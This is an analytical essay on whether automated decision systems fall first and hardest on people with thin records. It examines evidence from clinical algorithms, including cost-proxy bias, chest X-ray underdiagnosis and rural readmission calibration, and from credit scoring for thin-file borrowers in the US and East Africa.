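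Patients in group B have no doctor and get no diagnosis. Software that makes errors in 10% of their cases is worth $350 to each of them. Ignoring running costs, it would be better than no diagnosis at any error rate below one in three. The software has the same error rates as in the first model, and the planner again automates only group B.

In poorer countries, thin data and a shortage of doctors can coincide without anyone intending it. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*, a review of these countries, names limited access to qualified care as the immediate cause of poor health there and reports that more than 60% of the AI tools in use rely on data from rich countries. But need does not guarantee that tools arrive. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found few studies of tools that had got beyond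 design and development, and several of the studies described a lack of the staff and equipment to train and test models.

The shortage explanation holds only if people would get nothing without the software. This is plausible for a village without a radiologist, or for a borrower whom every lender refuses because she has no credit history. The explanation is much weaker when software takes away something a person already has. If no system had compared travel records with benefit claims, the Belfast mother would have kept receiving her payments. A planner could still defend such checks as protecting public money, but not as a service to her. Even in medicine, the alternative may not be nothing, because a patient whom the software wrongly reassures might otherwise have travelled to see a doctor.

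Organisations can also create the shortage of qualified checkers themselves. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of its software, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a related decision, in which an organisation weighs the cost of keeping staff able to check automated output against the harm from errors they would otherwise miss. Because even a little training costs money, an organisation that counts only the errors people contest may find that no training is worth paying for. After a few years, it could truthfully say that it has nobody able to do the checking.

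### Telling the two explanations apart

In both models, the organisation automates decisions about group B but not group A, so the order in which organisations automate cannot show which explanation is right. A gap in error rates cannot show this either. Cofone and Strandburg treat such a gap as a clue, since it may arise because a group has less data or because better decisions for that group would cost more than society wants to spend.

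Spending on safeguards is more informative. Suppose a phone call to each person before the decision would cut group B's error rate from 10% to 3%, at $15 a case. The call is worth $7 a case to the cost-cutting organisation, so it won't spend the $15, but it is worth $105 to the planner, because each error avoided turns a $1,000 loss into a $500 gain.

The cost-cutter and the planner differ even more over appeals. If a free helpline raised the share of errors that group B contests from 5% to 50%, the cost-cutter's expected cost would rise from $10 to $100 a case, and it would no longer have a reason to automate. It therefore benefits from leaving the helpline number off its letters. The planner would want people to call, because their complaints show where the software fails and give staff a chance to repair the harm.

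The shortage explanation is more convincing if an organisation does more testing, gives staff more power to override the system and offers more redress where it expects more error. For example, a benefits agency that knows its travel records miss families who cross a land border could try the system on those families before using it, give staff more time for their cases and keep paying them while it checks. If it gives them only the same protection as everyone else, or less, the explanation is much less convincing.

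Written safeguards are not enough to pass this test. Cigna's doctors formally decided each refusal, but a former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. An evaluator would need to know how long staff spend on each case and how often they change the result.

An organisation can also fail the test for lack of money or knowledge. Larger and more profitable hospitals are more likely to check their predictive models for bias, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, and a small hospital that runs no checks may have nobody to do them. Selective labels can hide the error rate even from an organisation that wants to know it. It therefore matters whether someone else, such as the vendor, the insurer or the ministry behind the clinic, could have paid for a check.

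Cofone and Strandburg's proposal does not require proof of motive. If a system's errors differed greatly between groups, the organisation would by default have to disclose more about the system, unless it could justify the gap. They would also examine moderately accurate systems with no such gap if these mainly affect people with little influence, such as benefit claimants, because poor work on those systems is more likely to go unchallenged.

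### Safeguards that poor clinics cannot afford

Requiring the same safeguards everywhere could keep useful tools out of the places that need them most. Changaris and Niameh (2026), in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, point out that American clinics for rural and low-income patients often lack complete data, technical staff and the means to audit software. Large hospital groups can absorb the costs of licences, security, training and continuous monitoring, even though insurers rarely pay for most of what the software does.

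If testing a tool costs $50,000 a year, a hospital with 100,000 patients pays 50 cents per patient, while a clinic with 2,000 pays $25, more than the $20 saving in the first model. Changaris and Niameh would still require every clinic to have clinicians review the output, be transparent and attend to bias, but would allow poorer clinics simpler paperwork, audits phased in over time and shared resources.

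*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* suggests matching safeguards to how independently a tool acts and how serious its errors would be, but how to do this in practice is still an open problem. A tool acts most independently where there is no doctor, so the heaviest requirements could fall on the clinics least able to meet them. Clinics would benefit more from sharing the work. Ten clinics with 2,000 patients each could split the cost of the $50,000 test at $2.50 a patient, and by pooling their records, they could collect as many cases in one year as a single clinic would in ten.

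## Clinical algorithms tested group by group

Researchers who have tested medical models on old records have often found that errors differ between groups. A shortage of training examples explains only some of these gaps. Others arise because developers trained the model on a misleading outcome, or because the patients differ from those in the training data.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

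In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The gap they found between the two groups is the best known in a clinical algorithm, and it did not come from thin data.

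The software automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, 46.5% of those put forward would have been Black, instead of 17.7%.

The developers had trained the software to predict medical costs as a stand-in for need, and it predicted costs about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an audit of the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients, for reasons that may include poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

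Changing the outcome that the model predicted reduced the bias. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have, because their costs would have been misleadingly low too. The researchers trained new models in the same way and found that Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total costs, 21% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 27% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to test a model that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

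This case only partly fits the claimed pattern, because the records were plentiful and everyone in the sample had insurance, most of it commercial.

### False all-clears on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on 707,626 X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda. They measured how often the models found nothing wrong in people whose records listed a disease. In the Boston data, the only set that included race and insurance, this error was more common for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. It was also more common for Hispanic women than for white women.

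The same groups got fewer false alarms. If the models had only made more random errors for these patients, both missed diagnoses and false alarms would have been more common, so the researchers concluded that the models were biased towards classifying them as healthy.

A shortage of data cannot explain all of these disparities. Women account for 48% of the Boston images, and the smallest combined groups did not consistently fare worst. In the Bethesda data, men and people over 80 got the most false all-clears, though the figure for the over-80s is based on only 37 test images.

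Faulty labels are one possible cause. The labels were diagnoses that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether the software worked equally well for every group. If radiologists overlook disease more often in Black patients, the labels will also contain the same mistakes.

Another is that the researchers used the same cut-off for every group. A model tends to rate people as healthy if they resemble a group in which few are ill, so a shared cut-off misses more of that group's sick members. The table shows the effect with invented numbers.

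| | 1,000 younger patients | 1,000 older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 500 |
| Sick people the model clears | 30 (30%) | 75 (15%) |
| Healthy people the model clears | 810 | 400 |
| Chance that a cleared person is sick | 4% | 16% |

A model can be twice as likely to miss illness in a younger patient as in an older one, yet a younger patient it clears can be much less likely to be sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern for women and younger people, whose illnesses were missed more often but whose all-clears were more reliable. When disease rates differ between two groups, no imperfect model can give both groups the same rates of false all-clears and false alarms and equally reliable all-clears. The researchers gave priority to false all-clears because a hospital that used the model to sort its queue would see the wrongly cleared patients late.

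Setting a separate cut-off for each group would even out the false all-clears, but the hospital would need to know every patient's group and have enough cases to choose each cut-off. Separate cut-offs might also create unequal numbers of false alarms.

The gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a test of a foundation model, a general-purpose system that learns from images paired with text, on the Boston X-rays. The model wrongly cleared patients at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The test included more than 25,000 images of each group, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

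### Too few records at rural hospitals

Rural hospitals provide clearer evidence of thin data. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) examined a score that a Tennessee hospital network uses to predict unplanned readmissions within 30 days. The network has an academic hospital in a city and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural areas. The researchers compared the scores with actual readmissions between August 2021 and December 2024.

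| Hospital | AUC | Records available in an average year | Records needed to adjust the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban academic | 0.63 | 42,303 | 14,244 |
| Larger rural | 0.68 | 3,187 | 16,461 |
| Smaller rural | 0.56 | 905 | 15,299 |

The score ranked patients best at one rural hospital and little better than chance at the other, so "rural" is too broad a category to predict how well a model will work.

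Both rural hospitals had a problem with calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated score gives 100 patients a 20% risk of returning, about 20 of them will return. The score was less well calibrated at the rural hospitals when the network had adjusted it using the urban hospital's patients. Each hospital could readjust it using its own patients, but statistical guidelines recommend roughly 15,000 records. The smaller rural hospital had 1,584 patients in 2024, and at that rate it would need almost ten years to collect enough.

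Pooling all three hospitals' records hardly helped, because the urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them and the adjusted score suited its patients. The researchers also tried copying the rural records until there were enough. This worked at the larger rural hospital but failed at the smaller one, probably because the adjustment fitted chance patterns in the records of a few hundred patients.

They also simulated the problem with intensive-care records from other hospitals and a model that predicts death. One group of southern hospitals had too few records. On a scale where zero means perfect calibration, copying its records gave 0.78, the best method of generating artificial patients gave 0.39, and pooling real records from all the southern hospitals gave 0.16. Pooling may have worked better because the other hospitals supplied a more balanced mix of records than in Tennessee. Small clinics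 might therefore do better to pool records with similar clinics than with a much larger neighbour.

Some health datasets include many rural patients. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) used 8.9 million hospital admissions of people aged 65 and over in Ontario, of which about 16%, or 1.4 million, involved rural residents. Their model predicted who would stay in hospital longer than medically necessary, with an overall AUC of 0.82. It ranked patients by risk about as well among rural residents as among urban ones.

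Calibration was less equal across groups. Even after the researchers adjusted the model to reduce the gaps, its calibration error was 21% to 36% larger for rural patients and people in areas with unstable housing than for their comparison groups. The data included 1.4 million rural admissions, so a shortage of examples cannot be the main reason for the rural gap. Adjusting the model by sex nearly closed the gap between men and women but worked less well for the unstable housing gap, so a hospital that corrects for one characteristic should recheck the others.

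Some datasets include many poor patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of work on low-income Americans, covers ten studies of predictive models, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.88. The highest score came from a study of 14.2 million people on Medicaid, which predicted gaps in nine measures of care quality. The lowest came from a study that predicted patients' social needs. The models predicted different outcomes, so the scores don't show how much of the difference came from the amount of data.

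Tests in rural America are still rare. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* covers work published from 2010 to April 2025 and lists 14 studies of predictive models. Only one of those studies included a test on patients from a different place.

### Poorer countries and locally trained models

The most striking figures on poorer countries are poorly supported. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*, the source of the 60% figure for tools that rely on rich-country data, also states in its highlights that locally trained models have 25% to 30% higher "predictive validity". The body of the article gives no source for either figure. The abstract makes a different 60% claim, that more than 60% of models rely on unrepresentative data. Data from an expensive private hospital in Mumbai, for example, would not represent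 India, but they would not come from a rich country either.

The second figure is hard to interpret because the review does not define predictive validity. A 25% improvement would raise an AUC of 0.70 to 0.875, a very large gain, if it applies to the AUC itself, but only to 0.75 if it applies to the margin above chance. The reviewers did not assess the quality of their 60 sources, and they advise readers to treat their figures as indicative trends. Neither figure can support a claim about how much worse imported tools are.

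The review does cite one direct test, in which a model from a rich country performed significantly worse at a hospital in Vietnam. This is a better basis for concern, although the review does not report the size of the drop or separate its possible causes. Vietnamese patients may have had different diseases, the hospital may have used different equipment, or staff may have recorded symptoms differently. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining on local patients might correct for a different mix of diseases but could not restore information that a cheaper scanner never captured.

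Local training can work with modest data. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* reports a model built on data from 1,782 patients, 770 of whom died. Its AUC was 0.769 on the patients used to build it and 0.753 when the researchers tested it on each hospital in turn after training it on the others. The small drop suggests that the model did not just learn patterns specific to one hospital. But the researchers did not compare it with an imported model, so the study does not show how much local training adds.

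A locally made tool can still miss many patients. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* describes qXR, software from a Mumbai company that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In a test at an Indian hospital where 34% of patients had the disease, it detected 71% of cases and correctly cleared 80% of the other patients. Among 1,000 such patients, it would miss about 99 of the 340 with tuberculosis and wrongly flag 132 of the 660 without it. It may perform worse on other patients, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the ones they tested.

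Training a model on local records does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. In *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, a heart-risk model built on Jordanian health records had an AUC of 0.854 for women and 0.757 for men. It missed 24% of high-risk women and 10% of high-risk men, and wrongly flagged 20% of low-risk women and 51% of low-risk men. Women fare worse if a flag leads to a free check-up, because the model misses more of those at high risk, but men fare worse if it leads to years of unnecessary medication, because more of them are wrongly flagged. The researchers could not compare rich and poor patients or ethnic groups, because the Jordanian system does not record income or ethnicity.

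Language models, which generate answers from patterns in text, are short of writing in the patient's language. Handwritten health records make the shortage worse, because developers cannot easily turn them into training text. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* warns that these models represent local languages poorly and may invent facts, but the paper it cites for this is about education. A direct test would put the same health questions to a model in, for example, English and Hausa, and have doctors fluent in both grade the answers without knowing which model version produced them. Neither that review nor the American rural one reports such a comparison, and the rural review found no studies of generative AI in a rural setting.

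### Patients who are harder to predict

Some gaps reflect the illness itself. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 but 0.85 for those aged 80 and over, although the test included similar numbers of each (1,968 and 1,840). About 17% of the oldest patients died, and many of the survivors were probably frail too, so the recorded facts may have distinguished them less clearly from those who died. This would be noise in the sense used earlier, and training on more old patients would not remove it.

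Differences by race were smaller, with AUCs between 0.88 and 0.91. Predicted and actual death rates differed by 2.4 percentage points for the 895 Black patients, so the researchers recommended recalibrating the model before any hospital used it. They did not adjust for the many comparisons they made, so one or two of the gaps they flagged may be due to chance. Still, death is a more trustworthy outcome than cost, because hospitals record it whether or not the patient can pay for tests.

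Another model did about equally well for every race. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports gaps between racial groups of only 0.011 in AUC and 3.4 percentage points in the share of readmissions missed. The AUC gap between insurance groups was larger, at 0.030, which the researchers attribute to differences in how complex the patients' cases are rather than to bias. That may be correct, but patients in the group with the lower AUC would still get poorer predictions.

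Equal accuracy is reassuring only if the records are equally good for each group. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also predicted costs accurately for both races. A readmission appears in the data only if a sick patient gets back to a hospital, so a patient who cannot afford the trip looks like a successful discharge. A model could predict readmissions equally well for rich and poor people and still underestimate how many poor people fall ill again.

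The evidence on race is also narrow. The intensive-care study, the readmission study and both X-ray tests that compared races used records from one academic hospital in Boston, which makes its records available for research. The four studies are therefore closer to one finding than to four independent ones, and they provide little information about clinics that lack the staff to prepare their records for researchers.

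### From wrong predictions to worse care

A gap in accuracy does not always lead to a gap in treatment. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out that the effect depends on how clinicians use the model, on whom, and on how large the gap is. Suppose two clinics use a readmission score that underestimates risk for rural patients. If one clinic phones everyone within two days and uses the score only to order the calls, the error delays some calls. If the other phones only the highest-scoring tenth, the error will leave some rural patients without a call. Testing the score on old records would not reveal this difference between the clinics.

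Such tests also leave out the clinician, who might have noticed the error. False alarms are easier to catch than false all-clears, because a false alarm brings the patient to a doctor who can order another test, whereas after a false all-clear a doctor may not review the case at all.

Obermeyer and colleagues are an exception because they knew which patients the hospital enrolled in its programme. Doctors received information about patients in the top 45% of scores and could recommend them for enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have made it 26.9%. Human review therefore corrected little of the bias in that hospital, even though doctors had more information than the score. Other factors, such as eligibility rules, also affected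 who enrolled.

Old records cannot show whether a prediction harmed patients if no one acted on it at the time. Measuring harm or benefit requires a controlled trial, such as the one researchers ran in Kenya. The readmission model in the Boston study has not yet gone through a randomised trial.

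## Credit scores tested on people with short credit histories

Lenders usually learn within a few years whether a borrower repaid, so credit records allow a more direct test of the effects of thin data than many hospital records do.

American lenders report their customers' loans to three private companies called credit bureaus. A scoring company uses these files to rank people by their chance of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years, and gives each person a number, typically between 300 and 850. The law bars scoring companies from using race, sex or salary. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) reports that the companies attribute about 35% of the variation in scores to payment history, 30% to the amounts owed, 15% to the length of the record, and 10% each to new borrowing and the mix of loan types. A thin file makes the score less reliable because it contains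 little evidence on any of these factors. If someone has held one credit card for a year and missed one payment, a model can't distinguish a forgotten bill from the start of serious trouble. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* notes that people with one or two blemishes on a very limited file are especially hard to assess.

Some people have no credit score. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, lowered that figure to 13.5 million, because the original data had left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people left out had no score either, so the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010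 fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. By 2020, 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no record. Roughly 25 million more (9.8%) had a record but no score, because the record contained too little information or no recent activity.

### Why scores are less accurate for some borrowers

In *How Costly is Noise*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among American mortgage applicants. They linked a credit bureau's 2009–2017 records on 50 million people with property deeds and a marketing database. They inferred from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and classified the quarter of people with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

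Lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have defaulted on a mortgage, a problem called selective labels. Blattner and Nelson addressed it by checking whether each applicant, approved or rejected, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan of some kind on file. The gaps between groups tended to be smaller among approved applicants alone, so a lender that tests its score on its own customers may underestimate those gaps.

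The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. If one of two minority applicants will default, the score would rank that applicant as the safer one about 20% of the time, compared with 14% for other applicants. The AUC gap by income was wider, at 0.787 against 0.868.

To find the cause, the researchers divided the score's error into three parts, much as Chen and colleagues separated bias, variance and noise. Approximation error arises when the model fails to capture how recorded facts relate to default in a particular group. Data error comes from gaps in the files. Irreducible error would remain even with ideal records.

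Blattner and Nelson found that changing the model barely moved the gaps, which suggests that approximation error is not the main problem. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each file. They tried a simple statistical model and two kinds of machine learning, fitted separate models to each group, and reweighted the training data so that small groups counted as much as large ones. The same facts predicted default in much the same way in every group, so tuning a model to minority or low-income borrowers added little information.

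Differences in the length, variety and default history of people's credit files accounted for about half of the gap in the score's accuracy between minority and other applicants. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made the score less accurate too.

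The other half came mainly from people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which the main bureaus often lack, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect unstable incomes are responsible, since someone whose earnings suddenly fall can default without any warning in the file, a problem that longer credit records would not solve.

### What a more precise score would change

Blattner and Nelson also modelled how a lender uses the score, to estimate what errors in the score cost. In their model, the lender combines each applicant's score with the average for similar applicants, and gives the score less weight if it is noisy. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

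Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Beth both score 700. Each comes from a group whose true creditworthiness averages 650 on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 40. The noise in Ana's score has a standard deviation of 20. Beth's file is thinner, and the noise in her score has a standard deviation of 44. The lender's best estimate for each of them is:

650 + 50 × 40² ÷ (40² + noise²)

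This gives 690 for Ana and 673 for Beth. A lender with a cut-off of 680 would accept Ana and refuse Beth, even though they have the same score and their groups are equally creditworthy on average. The lender does not need to know Beth's group, because it can see that her file is short.

The researchers also needed to know the highest default risk that banks would accept on a mortgage. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The default rate on those additional loans roughly indicates the highest risk banks accept. It was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which suggests that banks held both groups to about the same standard.

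Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others. In the model, making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's raised their approval rate by eight percentage points and closed about half of the gap. Almost half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people whom a lender would have accepted if it had known their true risk. The rest of the gap remained because the model left other disadvantages unchanged, such as lower and less secure incomes.

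According to the paper's abstract, equal precision could roughly halve the disparities in approvals and misallocated credit for disadvantaged groups, but this overstates the effect on approvals for low-income applicants. Their approval rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because a more precise score also identified people whom lenders had approved by mistake. The estimates for this group are also less certain, because the increase in lending before examinations provided weaker evidence for them.

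The researchers also simulated a lender that decided on the score alone. Mistaken refusals became more unequal between the groups, so the other information lenders used, such as the size of the deposit, had partly made up for the noisy scores. Automation could therefore hurt applicants with little credit history if it removes that information from the decision.

Being refused a loan also prevents people from building the credit history that would qualify them for one later. Blattner and Nelson argue that differences in access to credit could persist for this reason.

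The abstract of a later version from 2022, on Chicago Booth's website, does not repeat the estimate of one half, but its main conclusion is the same. Scores make more mistakes in both directions for disadvantaged groups, and machine learning, separate models for each group and non-traditional credit data all failed to remove the difference.

### Better models trained on the same records

Albanesi and Vamossy, by contrast, argue that better models can help. They trained a machine-learning model on credit files from a panel of one million American households, using only information that the law allows in a credit score, and predicted defaults over the following two years. The table compares the model's AUC with that of a conventional score on the same people, and with Blattner and Nelson's results.

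| Group | Mortgage applicants, VantageScore 3.0 (Blattner and Nelson) | People with credit files, conventional score (Albanesi and Vamossy) | Same people, machine-learning model (Albanesi and Vamossy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Others | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.910 |
| Low-income | 0.787 | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Others | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.908 |

The machine-learning model was more accurate than the conventional score for everyone, and the improvement was largest for disadvantaged groups. It more than halved the accuracy gap for both minority and low-income people. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to better use of poor data. They define thin files broadly, as those covering less than ten years or fewer than three kinds of loan. By that definition, 93% of the poorest fifth had thin files, compared with 39% of everyone else. If people under 30 had had the same mix of thick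 and thin files as older people, the conventional score's AUC for them would have risen by 0.040, but the machine-learning model's by only 0.014.

Both pairs of researchers agree that thin files make conventional scores less accurate, but they disagree about how much of the lost accuracy software can recover. One possible reason is that they studied different people, since mortgage applicants are a more select group than everyone with a credit file. Blattner and Nelson's models were also no more accurate overall than the commercial score. Albanesi and Vamossy's model was much more accurate than the score they tested, but that score may have been weak. Running both sets of models on the same applicants would help settle the question. Even the better model was less accurate for low-income people than for others, and neither study provides evidence about the seven million adults with no record.

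A more accurate model can also leave some groups worse off. Suppose a simple model gives 200 borrowers a 10% risk of default, and a better one separates them into half with a 5% risk and half with a 15% risk. Lenders will offer the safer half cheaper loans and charge the rest more. If most minority borrowers are in the riskier half, they will pay more on average, even though the predictions are better for everyone. A flexible model may also use proxies for a borrower's race.

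In *Predictably Unequal* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. It would probably raise approvals in every group, but it could also raise the average price of a loan for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Albanesi and Vamossy's results for mortgage borrowers are similar. Their model moved minority consumers up by about one percentile in the whole population but down by about one among people with a mortgage, equivalent to roughly five points on the score. The mortgage result uses each person's recorded race, whereas the whole-population result counts people as minority if most residents of their postal area are Black or Hispanic. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model helped young and low-income people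 than that it helped minority borrowers.

### Equal scores, unequal risk

Black borrowers default more often than other people with the same credit score. If thin files simply led lenders to underrate minority borrowers, those borrowers would default less often. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked the credit, census and tax records of more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people. People from poor families also defaulted more often than people from rich families with the same score.

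*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found something similar in prices. At a given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, so the lender's score had given them relatively favourable terms. Women paid slightly more than men relative to their risk. Letting the score use race would have raised interest rates for Black borrowers and barely changed them for other racial groups.

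People who always repay face a different problem, which doesn't show up in these averages. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* describes the same researchers' comparison of people who had spotless records both before and after they received a score. At age 25, Black people in this group scored more than 30 points lower on average than White people, and the gap shrank by more than half by middle age.

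Noise can produce both results at once. When a score cannot fully separate reliable borrowers from unreliable ones, it rates the reliable ones too low and the unreliable ones too high. In a group with a higher average default rate, more of the people with any given score will be unreliable borrowers rated too high. Blattner and Nelson's simulations confirmed that noise alone can make default rates differ between groups at the same score. A young Black applicant who will never miss a payment can therefore be rated too low by a score that, on average, underestimates the risk of Black borrowers.

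Bakker and colleagues trace the gaps in credit scores between groups mainly to missed payments in early adulthood, most often phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to debt collectors. Short records are not the main reason, since about 91% of Americans have a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race, family income or hometown. By that age, 73% of Black people had a serious missed payment on their report, compared with 36% of White people. Differences in income and wealth accounted for at most about a third of the gaps in missed payments.

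Other errors favour richer borrowers. Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, trained a model to predict default on 1.3 million loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The model identified 73% of the low-income borrowers who defaulted but only 56% of those who earned more than $100,000. The lender had charged the richer defaulters lower interest rates, which lowered the model's estimates of their risk. Removing income from the model cut the gap from 17 points to 7, and removing the interest rate as well cut it to 4.

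When a model misses a default, the lender loses money but the borrower benefits by getting the loan. Boddupalli did not measure how often the model wrongly flagged people who repaid. A model that flags more of the low-income defaulters will usually flag more of the reliable low-income borrowers too, so lenders using it would probably turn away poorer borrowers who would have repaid. The data cover only approved loans, so they exclude anyone the lender had already turned away.

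The study also found that cleaning the training data can add to the gap. Developers sometimes delete examples whose labels a model rates as unlikely, on the assumption that they are mislabelled. When Boddupalli applied this practice to genuine defaults, it deleted 2.4% of those by high-income borrowers and 0.4% of those by low-income borrowers. These shares are small, but the next model would learn from data that slightly understate how often high-income borrowers default.

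### Automated loans to Black-owned businesses

Some of the best evidence that automation can widen access comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, a US scheme set up during the COVID-19 pandemic to help firms keep their staff. Private lenders issued the loans and chose which firms to serve, but bore almost no risk because the federal government guaranteed the loans. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. Traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their loan processing.

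NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021) found that Black-owned businesses were least likely to get a loan from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement was most likely to affect the decision. Differences in how firms applied, their existing ties with banks, their performance and fraud rates could not fully explain the results. According to the paper, automation made small loans practical, extended banks' geographic reach and removed human bias.

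In this scheme, automated lenders served a disadvantaged group more than other lenders did, as the claimed pattern predicts, but the group gained from it. The result does not show that automation works well on thin files, because lenders with a federal guarantee did not have to predict whether a firm would repay. Software that processes applications quickly may still judge risk poorly.

### Lending by phone in East Africa

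In much of sub-Saharan Africa, many adults have no credit record, payslip or bank statement. Phone-based lenders instead use information such as call records, behaviour in apps, mobile-money transactions and repayment of earlier small loans. According to Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, this market began in Kenya in 2012 with a product called M-Shwari. It was lending several billion dollars a year there by 2022, when the central bank began formally supervising such lenders.

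In a Latin American sample, patterns in call records predicted who would repay a small loan. Among Kenyans eligible for M-Shwari, 34% took up a loan, and the loans mostly added to other credit instead of replacing it. The loans also made borrowers about six percentage points less likely to go without essentials after a loss of income. A full account of the effect on borrowers would also include how many default and how long a default on a small loan keeps them from getting other credit.

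Kanziga and colleagues built a model for people with thin files that combines a conventional scorecard with a machine-learning correction. On survey data from 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, it had an AUC of 0.869, against 0.854 for the scorecard alone. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the American scores, because the model was predicting whether a person had a bank account. The researchers use this as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all, and they warn against applying the results uncritically to default. Education, job and phone access evidently help to predict who has an account, but this doesn't show that a lender could tell which people without accounts would repay. On Taiwanese credit-card data, where the outcome was default, the model's AUC was 0.776.

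They also measured how much of each prediction came from the easily explained scorecard and how much from the machine-learning correction. Heavy dependence on the correction was 18 percentage points more common among rural people than urban people, and 32 points more common among less educated people than among those who had been to secondary school. A lender would find it harder to give clear reasons for a refusal to people whose predictions depended heavily on the correction.

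Part of this difference comes from arithmetic. If the scorecard predicts 60% and the correction adds five points, the scorecard supplies 92% of the total. If the scorecard predicts 5%, the same correction means it supplies only half. People with low predicted chances of having an account, who are often rural and less educated, therefore tend to fall in the hard-to-explain group. The researchers acknowledge this effect, which makes the size of the gaps uncertain.

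### Do lenders automate thin-file borrowers first?

Mainstream American lenders mostly exclude people with short credit histories. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that lenders generally presume people without a score are bad risks, and that many of them turn to expensive fringe lenders that neither require scores nor help build them. Landlords, utility companies and employers also increasingly check creditworthiness, so a missing score can keep someone from getting an apartment or a job.

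This exclusion is the opposite of early deployment, because a scoring model needs records and so reaches people with long credit histories first. If a lender's software rejects every blank file, an applicant without a score still gets an automatic decision, but it comes from a fixed rule and not from a model's assessment of her.

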